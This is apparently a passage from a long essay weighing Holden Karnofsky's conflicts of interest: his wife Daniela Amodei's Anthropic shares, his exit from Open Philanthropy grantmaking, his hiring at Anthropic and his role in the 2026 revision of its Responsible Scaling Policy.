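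Daniela Amodei could not sell everything, though, because a founder who has "sold too many shares" can lose her place in the founders' company, according to a Reuters story republished by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that founders keep their say even after giving away 98% of their shares, which implies a minimum of about 2%. For Amodei that would be about 4.8 million shares, worth about $400 million at the listing price. The voting rights are still a reason against full divestment, which is all Karnofsky claimed, but they give her no reason to keep the other 98%.

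The founders would keep control even if she lost her place. Six of them would remain, and the Class F share disappears only if fewer than three remain for 90 days. Deadlock would become more likely, since six people can split evenly. If the founders can't reach a majority, their share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the ordinary Class A votes.

The new structure supports Karnofsky's claim that selling would not make him impartial. After parting with 98% of her shares, his wife would still be president, chair the board and help cast the deciding vote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects that vote to let the founders largely run the company indefinitely. She would also keep her pay, which was $16.4 million in 2025. But selling could still reduce the conflict, because a person with both a spouse's career and a family fortune at stake has more reason to lean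 one way than a person with only the career at stake. And if the shares made no difference to the conflict, neither would the pledge to give them away.

In November 2026, Daniela Amodei and Anthropic's six other founders each sold 3,378,378 shares at the listing price, for about $280 million. Her sale was 1.4% of the October stake. Anthropic (2026) reported that existing shareholders sold 23,648,646 shares in the offering, exactly seven times the number each founder sold, so the founders were the only sellers. *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that they may sell up to 29% of their holdings once the company has published its first-quarter results. Scholl's suggestion is therefore far more practical than it was in 2024, when Anthropic's shares had no public market.

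### Would safety rules lower Anthropic's value?

Karnofsky also told Scholl that his advice ran against his financial interest. He wrote that the things he advocated would "almost universally" lower the expected value of the equity, if they affected it at all, though he did not expect everyone to agree.

Strict rules could plausibly hurt an AI company financially. Safety tests cost money, and a rule that delays a model's release until its safeguards are ready also delays the income from it. At Carnegie, Karnofsky planned to work on early warning signs of dangerous AI abilities and on commitments to pause development if protections were not in place. A long pause would badly hurt a company whose share price depends on rapid growth.

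But rules bind rivals too, and a company that already meets them has little extra to spend on compliance. Suppose a standard shrinks the market for advanced AI by 5% but raises one company's share of it from 20% to 22% because its rivals have to catch up. For every $100 that customers used to spend, the company's sales go from $20 to $20.90 (22% of $95), a gain of 4.5%. In this invented example, a rise in share to about 21.1% would be enough to offset the smaller market. Anthropic's stance is consistent with this. On Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, the company will accept outside evaluators but will not otherwise slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

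The answer also depends on what rules Anthropic would face without a voluntary standard. Such a standard may cost the company something compared with having no rules, but save it a great deal if it prevents a strict law. Ofer's worry about self-regulation is essentially about this comparison, which Karnofsky's claim about the equity does not address.

Some of his advice would have helped a company like Anthropic. In the 2023 interview with Wiblin and Harris, he set out four ways to reduce the risk from AI: alignment research, standards and monitoring, information security, and a successful, careful AI lab. He imagined a lab that built some of the world's biggest models, made a lot of money, spent some of it on safety research and had influence over regulation. He also made clear that an AI company could do great harm, and said he did not see starting one as a main pillar of reducing the risk.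 Still, listeners he persuaded would have been more willing to work for Anthropic or to trust it. "Almost universally" is too strong for that advice, though it is more plausible for the work he planned at Carnegie.

His position on a pause is better evidence in his favour, because a pause would clearly have cost his family money. He had written that "if it were all up to me, the world would pause now". He put the risk of transformative AI within a few years at more than 10%, and thought adequate protections could not be ready by then. He told Scholl that he persistently tried to make his view known to the people he dealt with, which someone mainly concerned with the share price would be unlikely to do.

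But the decision was not up to him, and he worked on a conditional policy, which lets companies continue until tests reveal a danger they can't handle. Another commenter, Greg Colbourn, urged him to use the Carnegie job to push for the pause itself. Karnofsky may well have been right that governments and companies would accept conditions but refuse a pause. The conditional policy would also cost Anthropic less, and if that influenced his judgement in the way Ofer described, he would have been no better placed than his critics to notice.

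## Karnofsky's exit from grantmaking and move to Anthropic

Karnofsky gave up his power over Open Philanthropy's grants in stages, beginning in March 2023, and by January 2025 he was working for Anthropic. He cited his marriage as a reason for only one of these steps, his 2024 move to Carnegie. Some observers see the sequence as a long-planned handover, while others see it as people moving within a single network that funds, oversees and staffs Anthropic.

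### Leave and a new title

In *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy to work on AI*, Karnofsky gave two reasons for going on leave. He thought transformative AI might arrive within the decade, though it probably wouldn't, and that he might help more by working directly on safety than by making grants. He had also always wanted to build several organisations instead of running one indefinitely. He wrote that he had been discussing with Berger, Tuna and Moskovitz since 2018 how Open Philanthropy could run without him, and that they had been preparing for this step for over a year.

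If the discussions began in 2018, they cannot have been a response to Anthropic, which did not exist yet. The date depends on Karnofsky's word, but Berger's promotion in 2021 is consistent with it. By Karnofsky's account, that promotion put Berger in charge of more than half of the staff and the giving. Karnofsky continued to oversee AI for another 21 months. A handover designed to deal with the conflict would probably have started with AI.

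Moskovitz commented that he was "excited and frankly somewhat relieved" by the change. He attributed this to the shortage of people with Karnofsky's knowledge of AI, which Karnofsky could now apply more directly, rather than to the conflict of interest. Another reader asked whether Open Philanthropy would spend less on long-term risks under Berger. Moskovitz expected it to spend more, and said that he, Tuna, Berger and Karnofsky had always made such decisions together. Karnofsky therefore had a say in how much money went to AI, as well as in which AI grants went ahead.

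Karnofsky had expected to be away for about three months, and to join or start another organisation if he went into safety work full-time. When he became Director of AI Strategy that July, he wrote that Open Philanthropy was the best place for this work, "at least for the time being". According to the organisation's tax returns on ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy* page, his co-CEO role ended on 23 July 2023. He had lost his executive authority, but the announcement did not specify how much influence he would have over AI grants in his new role. Applicants could reasonably have assumed that his opinion still counted.

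### The move to Carnegie

Karnofsky addressed that uncertainty when he left for the Carnegie Endowment in April 2024. He wrote that his work no longer included "significant involvement in grantmaking", and that confusion about this was a serious problem because he had overseen grants in the past. He wanted to get away from the power dynamics of philanthropy. He also thought Open Philanthropy would benefit if outsiders knew more clearly whether he had a say in its grants, particularly since his wife was president of a major AI company.

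This clearly acknowledged that the marriage made his position awkward for the organisation, but it came more than three years after the Amodeis left OpenAI to found Anthropic. The word "significant" allows for some involvement in grants after July 2023, so outsiders can't tell exactly when his influence ended. His new job gave him no authority over grants or any other resources except his own time. His Carnegie biography disclosed the marriage and his financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI.

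The farewell Berger published on Open Philanthropy's site the same day did not mention the marriage or any confusion about grants. A grantee who read only that notice would have learned that Karnofsky was leaving, but not that he considered his continued presence a problem.

### The board seat

Karnofsky kept his seat on Open Philanthropy's board in April 2024, writing that he would stay, again "at least for the time being". He had been on the Board of Managers since 2017, when Open Philanthropy described it as the equivalent of a non-profit's board of directors. Directors do not normally pick individual grants, but the chief executive answers to them, so Berger still answered in part to Karnofsky.

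There seems to have been no public announcement of when Karnofsky's board seat ended. The 2024 tax returns list him as a director of two of Open Philanthropy's legal entities, its research non-profit and a social welfare organisation that spent $58.6 million that year (listed on ProPublica as *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*). American non-profits have to list everyone who served as a director at any point in the year, so these entries do not prove that he was still there in December. But the 2023 returns gave the exact day his co-CEO role ended, and the 2024 returns contain no such note, so he probably served for the whole year. By 21 May 2025, Open Philanthropy no longer listed him on either of its main boards.

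Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025, so his roles there and at Open Philanthropy may have overlapped for almost five months or not at all. The 2025 returns should help, because they will list him if he served for even a day of that year. They will not cover the limited company that employs Open Philanthropy's grant investigators, which does not file public returns of this kind.

Any overlap would have been a serious conflict, because an Anthropic employee would have been helping to supervise the head of a major AI safety funder. Muehlhauser, who sat on Anthropic's board while doing policy work at Open Philanthropy, resigned from the board because the two roles conflicted. Karnofsky would at least have been some distance from the grants, since Open Philanthropy's new president, Emily Oehlsen, took over the AI work in March 2025, according to its *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*.

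### An unannounced hire

Anthropic did not announce that it had hired Karnofsky. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband to work on the company's AI* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) broke the news in Fortune in February 2025, after he had updated his LinkedIn profile. A company spokesperson confirmed that he was a member of technical staff, reported to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, and worked on the RSP and other safety planning for highly advanced AI. The reporters pointed out that three close family members now had influential roles at the company.

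Companies rarely announce a new member of technical staff, but Karnofsky was an unusual recruit. He had run a major funder of the field, sat on a rival's board, and just spent months at a think tank writing about the kind of rules that Anthropic follows. A short public notice would have taken Anthropic little effort.

Karnofsky reports to Kaplan, which keeps him out of his wife's direct line of management. This precaution is sensible but only partial, because Kaplan co-founded Anthropic with her and any manager might hesitate to overrule the president's husband.

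The job also changed the conflict. At Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky was supposed to be impartial between AI companies, which an Anthropic employee isn't expected to be. But the RSP is partly meant to restrain Anthropic when its models become dangerous, so whoever designs it sometimes has to argue against the company's commercial interests. Karnofsky's household had billions of dollars that depended on those interests.

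### The 2026 revision of the RSP

Anthropic released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Karnofsky led its development. Under the earlier versions, Anthropic said it would hold back a model that reached certain levels of ability until matching safeguards were ready. The new version replaced many of these commitments with recommendations for the whole industry and a promise to be more open about risks. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes one of the dropped commitments as a promise not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

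GovAI reports two of Anthropic's arguments for the change. The first is that if Anthropic slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The second is that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had become dangerous, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he predicted that the move away from "hard commitments" would upset some people. He argued that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and that it had warned it might do so if its rivals did not make similar commitments.

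Many of the replies in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* were angry. One commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements he had found clear and consistent. Another disagreed, because Karnofsky had promoted commitments to delay AI development until safeguards were ready. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected such commitments to work mainly by leading to regulation, and that he had generally discussed "escape clauses" too.

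The record supports Karnofsky on the escape clauses. His Carnegie report on if-then commitments, written before he joined Anthropic, included a sample clause that let a company stop complying if a rival without such commitments was close to building more capable models. He cannot have got the idea from working at Anthropic, but he was already married to its president, and the marriage could have influenced the report.

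One commenter in the discussion wrote that Karnofsky would become a billionaire "de iure uxoris" (by right of his wife) when Anthropic listed its shares, and found it astonishing that people could write such long replies without mentioning the conflict.

That is a fair complaint about this revision. In 2024 Karnofsky had argued that almost everything he advocated would lower the value of the family's shares if it affected them at all. Dropping a promise to pause probably does the opposite, because keeping the promise might have required the company to stop building or selling its best models. The revision could still be right, since a pause by one company may achieve very little if the others carry on. But anyone relying on Karnofsky's judgement of it should want a second opinion from someone with no stake in Anthropic.

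### A planned handover or a closed network

The case for Karnofsky is that he disclosed the marriage early, prepared his exit before Anthropic existed, and gave up his authority over grants long before he took the job. In a tribute under the Carnegie announcement, Moskovitz wrote that fourteen years of his and Tuna's giving would have looked very different without Karnofsky, particularly on farm animals and AI, which other advisers probably wouldn't have mentioned. Moskovitz knew Karnofsky's work as well as anyone, but he had also chosen him as an adviser and invested in Anthropic. His tribute is good evidence of how much Karnofsky influenced AI funding, but not of whether the marriage affected that influence.

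Sceptics look beyond Karnofsky to the people around him. In 2023, when Anthropic named the first trustees of the body that would elect most of its directors, a LessWrong commenter was surprised to see "the Open Philanthropy network taking all of the powerful roles". The commenter listed each trustee's connection:

- Jason Matheny had started an organisation with large grants from Open Philanthropy.
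- Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, which had received more than $100 million from it.
- Neil Buddy Shah had been managing director of GiveWell.
- Paul Christiano had long advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions.
- Zach Robinson had worked there for three years, more than half of them as chief of staff.

The trustees are supposed to be a check on Anthropic's founders. Former staff and grantees of an organisation that the president's husband used to run look less independent than strangers would. But the connections vary a good deal. Evidence Action works on global health, which Berger had overseen since 2021, so Bahl had little reason to feel indebted to Karnofsky for recent grants. Such overlaps also arise in a small field without favouritism, because few people have both the experience and the interest.

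The argument came up again in March 2025, after Daniela Amodei told Wired that she was no expert on effective altruism and thought the term a bit outdated. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* (2025), a post on the EA Forum, responded with a long list of the company's ties to the movement, including early investments by Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, three of the movement's largest funders. The post criticised Anthropic for a lack of candour but did not accuse anyone of steering grants.

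A commenter called Jason went further, writing that if the movement expects its allies to become rich from Anthropic, its members may go easy on the company, be too hard on OpenAI or slant their policy proposals. He suggested a firewall between grantmakers and any funders with a financial tie to Anthropic. An Anthropic employee pointed out that much of the strongest opposition to the company also came from people in the movement. That is evidence against the view that the network simply protects Anthropic, though critics who depend on the network's funders for grants may still hold back.

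If the sceptics are right about the network, Karnofsky's departure from grantmaking solved less than it seemed to. It removed the most obvious conflict, but the main funder still had a stake in Anthropic and many of his former colleagues remained at Open Philanthropy.

### Can trust replace rules?

In an EA Forum thread about Open Philanthropy's grant to an organisation called Helena, the discussion turned to the OpenAI grant. One participant said they would have been "highly suspicious" of that grant if they did not have a lot of trust in Karnofsky and Open Philanthropy. Another replied that no "single human on earth" could be relied on to resist a severe conflict of interest in such an influential and uncertain decision.

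The second participant was confident that Karnofsky had sincerely believed in the grant. The objection was about unconscious bias, so trust in his honesty did not answer it. People who have worked with Karnofsky may have good grounds for that trust, but they cannot easily pass it on to strangers, who can only look at Open Philanthropy's rules when deciding whether to believe the organization.

Taken literally, the reply would disqualify most people who know enough about AI safety to judge a grant, because they have some tie to the field. A rule only needs to require a reviewer who lacks the particular interest that makes the first person's judgement doubtful, and such a reviewer existed for most of these decisions.

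### Reasoning backwards from the Anthropic job

Karnofsky's 2025 job at Anthropic may be only weak evidence that he had favoured the company as a grantmaker. It is evidence only if he was more likely to take the job after favouring Anthropic than after treating it fairly, and the difference may be small. A person who sincerely believed that company safety policies could reduce the risk from AI would also want to work on one. If a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the marriage distorted his grantmaking, and that he was 60% likely to end up at Anthropic if it did and 40% likely if it didn't, the job should raise the reader's estimate from 20% to only about 27%.

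Other evidence would better distinguish the two accounts. If Karnofsky's interest in Anthropic influenced his decisions, the AI grants he oversaw from 2021 to early 2023 should favor the company more than those made after he went on leave. His successors might, for example, have funded more of its critics. The comparison would be hard to interpret because ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and transformed AI policy at about the same time. Records of the proposals he turned down would be more useful, since a bias against Anthropic's critics might not show up in a list of approved grants.

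Neither Karnofsky nor Anthropic has published the date when they first discussed a job. If they did so before March 2023, while he was still in charge of AI grants, that would badly damage the defenders' account. Talks that began after he moved to Carnegie would fit it well, although he would still have been on Open Philanthropy's board.

The timing of Karnofsky's leave counts modestly in his favour. He gave up control of the AI grants in 2023, just as governments were starting to consider rules for the industry. Someone who wanted to use Open Philanthropy's money to help Anthropic would have had a strong reason to keep that control. However, the standards he went to work on also mattered to Anthropic, so he still had a conflict of interest.

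Others have made the same move for reasons unrelated to Karnofsky's marriage. Joe Carlsmith, who had researched AI risk at Open Philanthropy since 2019, left for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude. In a long published explanation, he said he thought that companies like Anthropic were building a technology with a "double-digit" percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, but that Anthropic was probably still good for the world and he could do useful work there. Somebody with Karnofsky's views could have reached the same conclusion without being related to anyone at the company.

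One commenter also objected to Carlsmith's equity, arguing that a person whose work might show a model to be unsafe should not stand to lose a fortune by saying so. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real but planned to accept the equity for now, partly so he could donate some of it and partly for his own security and freedom. He said he might give it up later. An Anthropic employee replied that equity hardly affected his own decisions and that colleagues and status probably biased him more. Another commenter answered that people do not notice everything that influences them.

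Carlsmith could remove most of his financial conflict by refusing the shares, but Karnofsky could not do the same by refusing his own, because nearly all of the family's stake belonged to his wife.
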